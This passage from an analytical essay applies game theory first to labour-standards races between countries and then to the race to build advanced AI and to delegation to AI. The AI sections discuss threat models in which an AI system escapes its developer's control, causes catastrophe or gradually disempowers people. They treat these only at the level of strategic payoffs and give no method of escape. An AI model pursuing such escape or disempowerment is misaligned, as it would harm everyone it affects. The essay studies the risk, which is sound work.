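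In theory, the incentive to cut is strongest for union rights. *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value, Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2021) models governments that choose what share of a foreign company's surplus its workers can bargain for once the company has built its factory. Stronger bargaining rights bring workers more money from each company but attract fewer companies. When there are many similar host countries, a small increase in these rights can drive almost all of the companies elsewhere, and in the limit competition removes the rights altogether. Cheaper transport makes it more profitable to produce abroad, but it has no effect on bargaining rights in this model because it raises the benefits and costs of strong rights in the same proportion. Im and McLaren looked for both effects in data and found little sign that globalisation moves bargaining rights in any direction.

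### What the models assume

Im and McLaren's result that governments choose strict standards depends on the assumption that governments maximise their citizens' welfare. *Labour policy and multinational firms* (Bhattacharya and Sen, 2021) drops that assumption. In its model, two countries supply different kinds of labour to one multinational company, and each government sets the wage that gives its workers the highest total income. A lower wage brings more jobs, but if the company cannot easily replace one kind of labour with the other, the new jobs don't make up for the lower pay. Neither government ever sets the lowest possible wage, and in some cases both set the highest wage the company will accept. But a government that also cares enough about the company's profit, perhaps because its officials take a share, may push wages down to the minimum. Such a government resembles the minister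 described earlier, who felt only a fifth of the harm from cutting standards.

Im and McLaren also assume that workers know the conditions they are accepting and can leave for another employer. Otherwise there is no reason to think that employers' own standards are efficient, and stricter government rules may correct a market failure. For example, a worker who cannot judge whether a factory building is safe has not agreed to the risk in exchange for higher pay.

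Their model also has no unemployment. When a country loses orders, its wages fall, but everybody still has a job. The model therefore leaves out the cost of closed factories and understates the fear of being undercut.

### Do countries' standards fall together?

*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) tests whether countries weaken labour standards in response to cuts elsewhere. It covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and uses Mosley and Uno's index of 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as the rights to form a union, bargain and strike. Higher scores mean stronger rights. The average was 25.7, while scores in developed countries reached 76.5. The index leaves out minimum wages and working conditions.

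The study estimated how closely each country's score followed the average of all other countries' scores in each year, with larger economies given more weight. Because countries influence each other, it used the other countries' characteristics, such as their politics and income, and earlier scores to isolate their effect on each country. If all other countries' scores fell by one point, a country's score fell by about 0.41 points. A fall of 2.4 points elsewhere, which is one standard deviation, lowered it by about one point, or 3.8 per cent of the average score. With other ways of weighting the countries, the estimate ranged from 2.5 to 6.1 per cent.

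A response of 0.41 is large enough to spread a decline but too small to make it grow without limit, because each round of reactions is less than half the size of the one before. If every country had its own reason to cut its score by one point, their reactions to one another would turn this into a fall of about 1.7 points in the same year.

Countries followed each other more consistently in enforcing labour laws than in writing them. Davies and Vadlamannati split the index into laws on the books and violations in practice. With the main weighting, a one-standard-deviation fall in other countries' scores lowered a country's score for practice by 3 per cent, while the effect on its laws was not statistically significant. They suggest that a government that repeals a law invites criticism from abroad, whereas one that ignores violations can keep its laws and still offer companies cheap labour.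 Countries that had ratified the ILO conventions on union rights tended to have better laws and worse practice, which fits this explanation. Some governments may also have been unable to enforce the laws they had passed.

The reaction was strongest among countries whose rights were already weak. A one-standard-deviation fall in the scores of other weak-rights countries lowered their own score for practice by 4.3 per cent. The same calculation among countries with stronger rights gave a fall of 0.8 per cent. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries, including developed ones, and again finds the strongest competition among developing countries with weak standards.

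The estimate depends on how the analysis allows for changes over time. Davies and Vadlamannati used a steady trend. When they allowed each year its own level, the reaction became strongly negative, as if countries improved their rights when others cut them. They attribute this to how the average is built. Each country is left out of its own comparison group, so a country with strong rights is always compared with a weaker group than a country with weak rights is. This is a real flaw in the yearly comparison, but the main result still depends on an assumption about the trend, in a period when rights were declining in most regions at once.

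Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, criticised the earlier studies on other grounds. They argued that a large economy is not necessarily a competitor, and that a study that mixes improvements with declines can mistake a race to the top for a race to the bottom. They measured how similar each pair of countries' exports were and how much of each product the competitor sold, so that a change in China, for example, would affect Cambodia more than the reverse. They then looked only at countries whose competitors' practices had worsened. In datasets of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, they found no effect distinguishable from zero. They also found that countries did not improve their practices when competitors improved theirs, although one would expect them to if competition had been holding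 them back.

Their test better measures who competes with whom, and it weakens the case for a general race driven by exports. It does not rule out a race for foreign investment, the kind Davies and Vadlamannati had in mind. Neither study measured what a country gained by cutting standards. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that politicians might cut standards merely because they believe investment will follow, and studies disagree about whether it does. A government's reaction to its rivals is thus weak evidence about T − R, since even a strong reaction could come from a mistaken belief or a fear of being undercut.

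### What protections cost in Indonesia

Evidence from Indonesia in the 1990s is more direct, although it measures the cost of raising pay rather than the gain from cutting it. The United States threatened to withdraw tariff privileges covering nearly a quarter of its imports from Indonesia, and the Indonesian government doubled the real minimum wage in response. At the same time, activists campaigned against sports brands such as Nike, Reebok and Adidas over conditions in their suppliers' factories. The minimum wage applied to all manufacturers, but the campaigns concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear, so the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse could separate the effects of the two by comparing plants before and after.

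Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, estimated that the higher minimum wage raised unskilled workers' real wages by 25 per cent between 1990 and 1996 and reduced their employment by as much as 10 percentage points. If a tenth of the jobs were lost, workers' total pay still rose by about an eighth (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125). Reversing the policy to win the jobs back would then have lowered unskilled workers' total pay. Similarly, in Bhattacharya and Sen's model, a wage cut brings in some work, but not enough to make up for the lower wage.

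The campaigns raised pay too. *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse 2005) reports that average annual pay for production workers at exporting textile, clothing and footwear plants rose from $623 in 1990 to $886 in 1996, in constant dollars. Pay at other exporting plants rose from $824 to $905, an increase $182 smaller. In the districts that activists targeted, wages at foreign-owned and exporting textile, clothing and footwear plants rose by 20 to 25 per cent more than at similar plants elsewhere.

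The owners paid for at least part of the pay increase. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, found lower profits, less investment and a higher risk of closure for small plants, but no significant effect on employment. They note that demand for these products was growing and that surviving plants hired enough workers to replace the lost jobs, so the employment result does not prove that buyers ignored the higher cost. In a shrinking market, Indonesia might have lost many more orders after the same pay increase.

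Enforcement weakened as Indonesia's legal minimum wage rose. In 1990, about 63 per cent of domestically owned plants paid production workers an average wage of at least the minimum, but fewer than 40 per cent did so in 1995. Among foreign-owned plants, the share fell from almost 90 per cent to 70 per cent. Because evasion grew as the law became much stricter, the law is a poor guide to what employers actually paid.

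Evidence on safety is more limited. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,136 workers, stricter enforcement of safety rules seemed to drive some customers away. Im and McLaren quote a press commentary from 2014 reporting that Western companies were placing orders in Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia instead. The commentary fits their model of similar exporters, but it gives no figure for the orders lost, and customers might also have left because the disaster damaged Bangladesh's reputation.

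### Could protections pay for themselves?

All these calculations treat a protection as a cost. Im and McLaren leave out improvements that also raise output, such as better lighting, because employers have no reason to resist them. If many protections also raised output, a country would gain nothing by removing them, even before counting the harm to workers.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Business Research have tested this with an index of labour laws in 117 countries from 1970 to 2013. Menashe, who summarises their studies, reports that employment protection is positively associated with productivity and innovation, more clearly in the long term than in the short term. In some countries, limits on working time were associated with higher productivity and lower unemployment. In the most recent study she cites, which covers 95 per cent of the world economy, stronger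 worker protection is associated with rising employment and a larger share of national income for labour. The benefits are most likely where governments enforce the laws and people widely regard them as legitimate.

An association of this kind can arise even if protection doesn't raise productivity. In Im and McLaren's model, the causation runs the other way, because higher productivity raises incomes and richer workers demand better conditions. A competent government might also write better labour laws and run the economy better. The Cambridge index records laws, which were only weakly correlated with practice (0.20) in Davies and Vadlamannati's sample. Im and McLaren also cite a study in Costa Rica that found no productivity gain when multinationals made their suppliers treat workers better. The Cambridge studies are a good reason to doubt that deregulation brings prosperity, but they don't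 show that a factory would save nothing by dropping a protection.

### Two per cent for a factory and for a country

Suppose a clothing order costs a factory $100 to produce, of which $20 is labour. A protection that adds 10 per cent to labour cost adds $2 to the order, so a government that removes it cuts the factory's costs by about 2 per cent.

If the factory sells the order for $103, it earns $1 with the protection and $3 without it. It could also pass the saving on by charging $101. A buyer offered the same shirts at $103 and $101 by factories in two countries may well place the whole order with the cheaper one, so a 2 per cent difference in price can determine whether a factory has any work. If labour was also a fifth of costs in the Indonesian plants, the extra wage increase of 20 to 25 per cent in the targeted districts added 4 or 5 per cent to their costs. A factory with the margins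 in this example could not have absorbed that.

Most of what a factory saves by dropping the protection is a loss to others in the country. A country with a national income of $100 billion a year might export 100 million of these orders, worth about a tenth of its income. Suppose it drops the protection and competition forces its factories to pass the whole saving on to foreign buyers. If the protection was worth to workers exactly what it cost, they lose $200 million a year on the existing orders, and the foreign buyers gain the same amount.

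The country can only make up for this by winning new orders. Suppose that each one brings $1 in profit and pays $20 to workers who would otherwise have earned $15. The country gains $6 per order, and needs about 33 million more orders to break even. If they come from an equal rival that has kept its protection, the rival loses $8 on each, because its workers lose the protection, worth $2, as well as the extra pay. The game depends on how many orders move when only one country cuts (payoffs in millions of dollars a year):

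| Orders that move | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | −80 | 0 | −200 | −160 | Harmony |
| 30 million | −20 | 0 | −200 | −240 | Assurance game |
| 50 million | 100 | 0 | −200 | −400 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The same protection produces three different games, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if a 2 per cent price difference moves more than a third of the rival's orders. Even if half of them move, a country that weakens the protection alone gains $100 million, or 0.1 per cent of national income. A country that keeps the protection while its rival weakens it loses $200 million (P − S) compared with weakening it too. If the protection were worth $4 per order to workers instead of $2, as a building safety rule might be, the country would need 67 million new orders to break even.

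A small exporter with many similar neighbours could gain much more. If it took 50 million orders from each of ten neighbours, it would have six times its original business and gain $2.8 billion, or 2.8 per cent of its income. But it would have to find workers to fill those orders, and their wages would rise long before the orders were filled. The neighbours would also have time to respond.

In the example, factory owners earn $100 million a year when both countries keep the protection. If only their own government removes it, they earn between $120 million and $150 million, depending on how many orders move. They therefore favour a lone cut in every row of the table, including the two in which their country loses. If both governments remove the protection, the owners earn $100 million again, but they would lose orders if their own government restored it first.

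## Is the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Cutting labour protections mostly hurts workers in the country that does it, whereas building dangerous AI could hurt everyone, because a system that escaped its developer's control might be as dangerous to the rival as to the developer. In the accounts used earlier, such a shared harm can remove the temptation to defect first. The AI race could therefore be an assurance game if governments think the harm outweighs even an enormous prize for winning.

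In models of this race, a country restrains itself by developing AI slowly and carefully, or not at all, and defects by speeding up. Most models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass human abilities. They represent the danger as a single catastrophe and leave out gradual loss of human influence.

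### Cutting corners one step at a time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model that several later ones build on. Each team has a random level of capability, between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams, and 0 if there is a disaster.

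Suppose two teams don't know their own capability or each other's. The maximum capability is 1, and e is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. Half of races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, although it would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and an e of only 0.5, both take full precautions.

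If the teams in the first example could choose only between full and half precautions, they would be in an assurance game. A team that halved its precautions alone would win 87.5 per cent of the time, but half of its wins would end in disaster, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.44. If it cut its safety level only to 0.8, its expected payoff would rise to 0.54. Its rival would then do best to go somewhat lower, and the teams would keep undercutting each other until safety fell to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet. Most later models allow only two moves, which can make restraint look more stable than it would be if countries could reduce precautions a little at a time.

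### The RAND model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

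The four payoffs are:

- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

The gain from moving alone, T − R, is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. Here, 0.5 − x is how much accelerating adds to a country's chance of coming first, and A − B is how much better it is to come first than second. The loss from holding back alone, P − S, is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The value of mutual restraint, R − P, is c.

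The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which is the assurance game under another name. Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so that (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6:

| c | T | R | P | S | T − R | P − S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
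| 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 1.6 | Assurance game |

Raising the shared harm, c, from 1 to 3 turns a gain of 0.6 from accelerating alone into a loss of 1.4. But the loss from holding back alone stays at 1.6 however large c is, because c lowers both P, the payoff when both sides accelerate, and S, the payoff from holding back alone, by the same amount.

The larger c is, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. A country that holds back always gives up 1.6, and it avoids c only if the rival holds back too. When c is 3, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 53 per cent likely to do the same (1.6 / 3). When c is 16, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

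This analysis depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that AGI arrives whatever the countries do, so they lose nothing by mutual restraint and R − P can't be negative. If acceleration also brought new medicines or economic growth sooner, both governments might prefer a race to a treaty, which would make the game a deadlock.

The other assumption is that both countries lose c even if the careful one wins. If they instead lose c only when a country that accelerated comes first, a country that holds back against an accelerating rival has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the damage. With the same numbers, P − S becomes 1.6 − 0.3c and T − R becomes 1.6 − 0.7c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma while c is below about 2.3 and an assurance game up to about 5.3. Above that it is a harmony game, in which each country does better to hold back whatever its rival does. The type of game therefore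 depends both on how bad the catastrophe would be and on whether a country can make the world safer by itself.

### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

A single number for c combines how bad a catastrophe would be with how likely it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, separates the two. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to such an AI is worth −W. If the winner loses control, both sides get D, a large negative number. This happens with probability p. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning, so W and −W cancel out:

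- T = (1 − p)W − p|D|
- R = 0
- P = −p|D|
- S = −(1 − p)W − p|D|

Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the expected loss from catastrophe, p|D|, is greater than the expected gain from winning, (1 − p)W. Restraint can therefore be stable once p, the probability of catastrophe, exceeds W / (W + |D|). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

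The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash thinks nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them and can retaliate if attacked, whereas building superintelligence is the same as using it and leaves the loser no chance to respond. The formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent only if |D| equals W, meaning that human extinction would be as bad for a country as victory would be good.

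Ash's fear of losing doesn't affect the threshold between the two games. Suppose W is 10, losing is worth −10, D is −90 and p is 20 per cent, which makes the race an assurance game. A side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do so. If losing were worth −50 instead, the race would still be an assurance game, but the required confidence would rise to 71 per cent. A government that fears its rival's victory may therefore race even though it has no wish to win.

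The post also finds that the race can be a deadlock. If winning is worth more than losing costs, the average result of a race is positive, and at a low enough risk both sides prefer racing to restraint. With W at 10, D at −90 and losing at −2, the game is a deadlock while p is below about 4 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma up to 10 per cent and an assurance game above that. It becomes harmony only when p is exactly 100 per cent, when holding back is never worse than building because any AI would destroy both sides.

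This last result assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In a comment under the post, its author concedes that if the loser's AI might also escape, harmony could cover the whole upper range of p. Suppose that the two AIs are equally dangerous and fail independently, that losing is again as bad as winning is good, and that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10 per cent and an assurance game when p is between 10 and 11 per cent. Above 11 per cent it is harmony, because a second project would add so much danger that a country would do better to lose the race than to join it.

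### When one country is ahead

So far both countries have had the same chance of winning, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one of them a lead. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W here measures how much the winner takes, from nothing (0) to everything (1). Both countries lose C in a catastrophe. A country that pauses takes full precautions. One that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

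They find four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Their formulas give the following ranges for C when the winner takes everything and the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence is low:

| | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
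|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries level** | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| **Leader has an 88% chance if both make the same choice** | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

The second row with C at 2 shows how Subversion works. If both countries pause, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning. If it races alone, its chance rises to 38 per cent, and its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21 even after allowing for the danger. The leader could restore its 88 per cent chance of winning by racing too, but if it keeps pausing, it still wins 62 per cent of the time, and it wins safely. Its expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races, so it lets the laggard race.

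In the terms used earlier, the leader has the payoffs of a harmony game and the laggard has those of a prisoner's dilemma. The labour race can be similar, with a rich country that keeps its protections whatever happens and a poor one that always gains by cutting its own. In the AI race, however, the leader's restraint leaves it with nothing to offer. The laggard would rather both countries paused than both raced, but it has no reason to make concessions for a pause that the leader will make anyway.

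A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser gets 30 per cent of the value of winning, two evenly matched countries can sustain a mutual pause when C is above 0.8, rather than 1.6. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

Roussel and colleagues present their result as support for a moratorium on superintelligence. But in their equations, one country still wins the race and gets a safe superintelligence when both pause, so "pausing" is closer to careful development than to stopping. Actually stopping would mean giving up the benefits of that superintelligence for as long as the moratorium lasted, so the thresholds for a real moratorium could be higher.

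### Seeing the rival speed up

Countries can change their pace during the race. In the second half of their report, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and add interim returns, such as profits from products developed along the way. In this model, restraint is easier to sustain if steady development pays well in the meantime, if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and if the countries can punish each other for speeding up.

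Suppose that, in the model's prisoner's dilemma with c at 1, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and interim returns are the same at either pace. Both countries agree to hold back, and if either cheats, both accelerate permanently. A country that keeps the agreement has an expected payoff of 6. If it cheats and its rival notices after one round, its expected payoff is 5.16, because there is only a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives while it is ahead. If the rival takes ten rounds to notice, that chance rises to 65 per cent and the expected payoff from cheating rises to 6.04. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on how quickly each country can detect cheating by the other.

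In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

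Suppose that a firm racing at full speed adds 20 per cent a year to its own profits and takes 10 per cent a year from its rival's, and that safety research moves at half speed. Compared with pacing, racing then adds 10 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth if only that firm races, but 5 if both do. These two numbers mark off three regions, according to the yearly risk of disaster once AI is ahead of safety research:

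| Risk of disaster | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

Below 5 per cent, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, even after allowing for the disaster, which is closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 per cent, permanent racing breaks down because a leading firm would gain by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

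In the middle region, both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, but each would gain by racing if the other did not respond. If they had to choose once and for all, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. But because each can see the other speed up and respond immediately, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. AI companies develop and use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn about a breakthrough for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a new model becomes visible and starts to earn money and create risk. Pacing fails at any delay in the lowest region, survives any delay in the highest, and survives in the middle only if the delay is short enough. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 30 per cent a year and a constant risk of 7 per cent a year,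 the longest delay that pacing can survive is about two years. A firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a large enough lead to gain from racing even if its rival then races for ever.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. When e is 0.5 in their two-team example, the risk of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability and 42 per cent if everyone's is public. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But the teams set their safety levels only once, so a team can learn from the information that it needs to gamble but can't use it to enforce a bargain. Countries that can respond to each other have more to gain from openness, though knowing that a race is close may still frighten them.

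Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, and they say only that their results might apply to the United States and China. A government would count the lives lost in a disaster as well as the lost income, which favours pacing. It may also fear defeat more than a firm fears losing customers, which favours racing.

### The trust dilemma and the case for racing

The main argument for an American race to superintelligence is that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise and argue that it makes racing more dangerous than supporters of the race think.

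If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it, or to steal the results. Better security against theft would make an attack more tempting. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end democracy in the country that won.

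Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a country gets 10 if both hold back (R), 2 if it races alone (T), 1 if both race (P) and 0 if it holds back alone (S). (The printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to hold back too. They infer that an agreement could work even if inspection were far from perfect.

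Another of their examples is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and regards that as equally bad. The United States will then build, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The safer a government thinks its own project is, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back, and a government that trusts its engineers would need to be nearly certain.

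Their third danger, the end of American democracy, would mainly be a domestic harm, whereas war and loss of control would harm both countries. A country can avoid a domestic harm by holding back alone, so if that harm were large enough, the game would be harmony. But the officials who expected to control the superintelligence might see the concentration of power as a benefit, much as the minister in the labour example felt little of the harm to factory workers.

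Others think racing is the dominant strategy. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" because a country could break out of it too easily and gain a decisive advantage. This is a claim that T is greater than R. Many other arguments for racing are about P − S. After a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's investment of more than $53 billion in AI and, according to Roussel and colleagues, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be true, but it would also be true in an assurance game.

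Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the most developed argument that the danger won't stop the race. Because a catastrophe would strike both sides equally, the same loss appears in every payoff and cancels out when a country compares deploying first with waiting. Countries may therefore deploy an AI even when they expect to be worse off for it on balance. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because countries keep racing while the expected outcome deteriorates. He also expects that smaller disasters along the way wouldn't slow them down.

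Tan's model is compatible with RAND's, although he contrasts the two. He assumes that the race is under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of P − S in RAND's model as well, and it matters there only because each country might still believe that the other will hold back. If neither country can believe that any longer, the race will continue as Tan describes, even in an assurance game. His result also requires that a country's own restraint does not reduce the danger, which would be false if two hurried projects are riskier than one.

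Some recent models keep the structure of a prisoner's dilemma but change the moves or the players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a game where cooperation would bring the most growth, but each country's dominant choice is to sabotage the other's progress. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, so a larger market can leave all of them worse off.

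In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters believe, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. The second point doesn't apply in a game where both sides choose at once, but it matters if the rival can see what the other side is doing before it chooses. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) calls the competition a stag hunt because many countries can use the same AI model without using it up, so cooperation offers large gains. This is a good argument that mutual cooperation is better for a country than mutual racing (R > P). It doesn't show that mutual cooperation is also better than racing while others cooperate (R > T), as a stag hunt requires, since a country might share in those gains and still benefit from getting ahead.

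### The risk that governments perceive

Nobody knows the true value of p or c, and governments will act on their estimates. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year. Both show concern, but a government can sign a declaration without giving anything up. Two heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, have been more specific. They don't decide whether their countries race, but both have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, which reaches the threshold if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

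Greater fear of AI may not change the game if governments also come to value winning more. Aschenbrenner argues that governments which take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also realise that economic and military dominance is at stake. In RAND's model, multiplying A, B and c by ten makes every payoff ten times larger, which doesn't change the game. The game changes only if governments' fear of the danger grows relative to the value they place on the prize. Evidence that AI is becoming more powerful may increase both, whereas evidence that developers can't control it mainly increases the fear.

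Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that in RAND's example country 1 believes c is 1 and country 2 believes it is 3. As with the two unequal countries in the labour example, country 1's temptation to accelerate is enough to make both do so. Country 2 then gets a payoff of 3 instead of 6, by its own estimate. Both would prefer a treaty, but only country 1 would be tempted to cheat on it.

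The United States and China may not agree that they are racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that the Trump administration has proclaimed its determination to win, while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the American government should ask what it would gain by racing while China is not, and whether doing so would lead China to race too, rather than what it would lose by holding back while China races.

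Two governments that agree about the danger can still race if neither knows that the other agrees. Suppose both believe c is 3, but each thinks the other believes it is 1. Each then expects its rival to accelerate whatever it does itself, so it accelerates too. Each gets 3 instead of 6, although each would have held back if it had known what the other believed.

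## Are the payoffs different when the question is how much to hand over to AI?

In the race to build advanced AI, most of the gain comes from being first, whereas delegation has no endpoint to reach first. A ministry that hands its correspondence to an AI system saves the clerks' salaries that year whether or not a foreign ministry does the same, and it can then consider handing over its tax assessments.

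In the accounts used earlier, the saving from delegation is b, the direct gain from defecting. If b is large enough, delegation is a deadlock. RAND's basic model of the race to build AI doesn't include this gain. A breakthrough race is also usually modelled as one large choice, whereas delegation consists of thousands of small ones, each with its own gain and harm. Showing that the race to build AI is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't settle what kind of game delegation is.

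The order in which people delegate tasks to AI depends partly on how easily they can check the results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, note that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Companies then moved on to whole jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, mention that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents, and that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Block's chief executive said the company made the cuts because AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future in which companies let AI choose their investments and suppliers, and states let it draft laws, decide court cases and run much of their policing.

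### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that firms and states that keep people in charge fall behind, and it also explains why institutions serve people. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices, fight wars and obey most laws without being forced, so governments have had a reason to educate them and extend their political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers and soldiers, who may refuse an order. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working.

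If AI does the work, protects the government and funds it through taxes on AI owners' profits, the government has less reason to look after its citizens. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to be the better choice when someone has to decide who does that work.

The paper lists three reasons for states to delegate. Rivals that delegate may become stronger, AI may run an administration more cheaply and consistently, and AI officials don't take bribes, build up their own power or object on principle. Only the first reason depends on other countries. The other two would apply even to a government with no rivals, so they belong in b rather than in g or l, the gains and losses from competition.

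The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. These governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less need to listen to anyone else. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). In *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) overstate the problem when they say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend much of their oil money on public jobs and services. The comparison is better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would become poor. Norway shows that a country with strong democratic institutions can become rich from oil and remain a democracy.

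Optimists reply that most workers will keep their jobs and do them with AI's help. If so, governments would still depend on them for taxes and much else, and the argument would be much weaker.

### Which harms cross borders?

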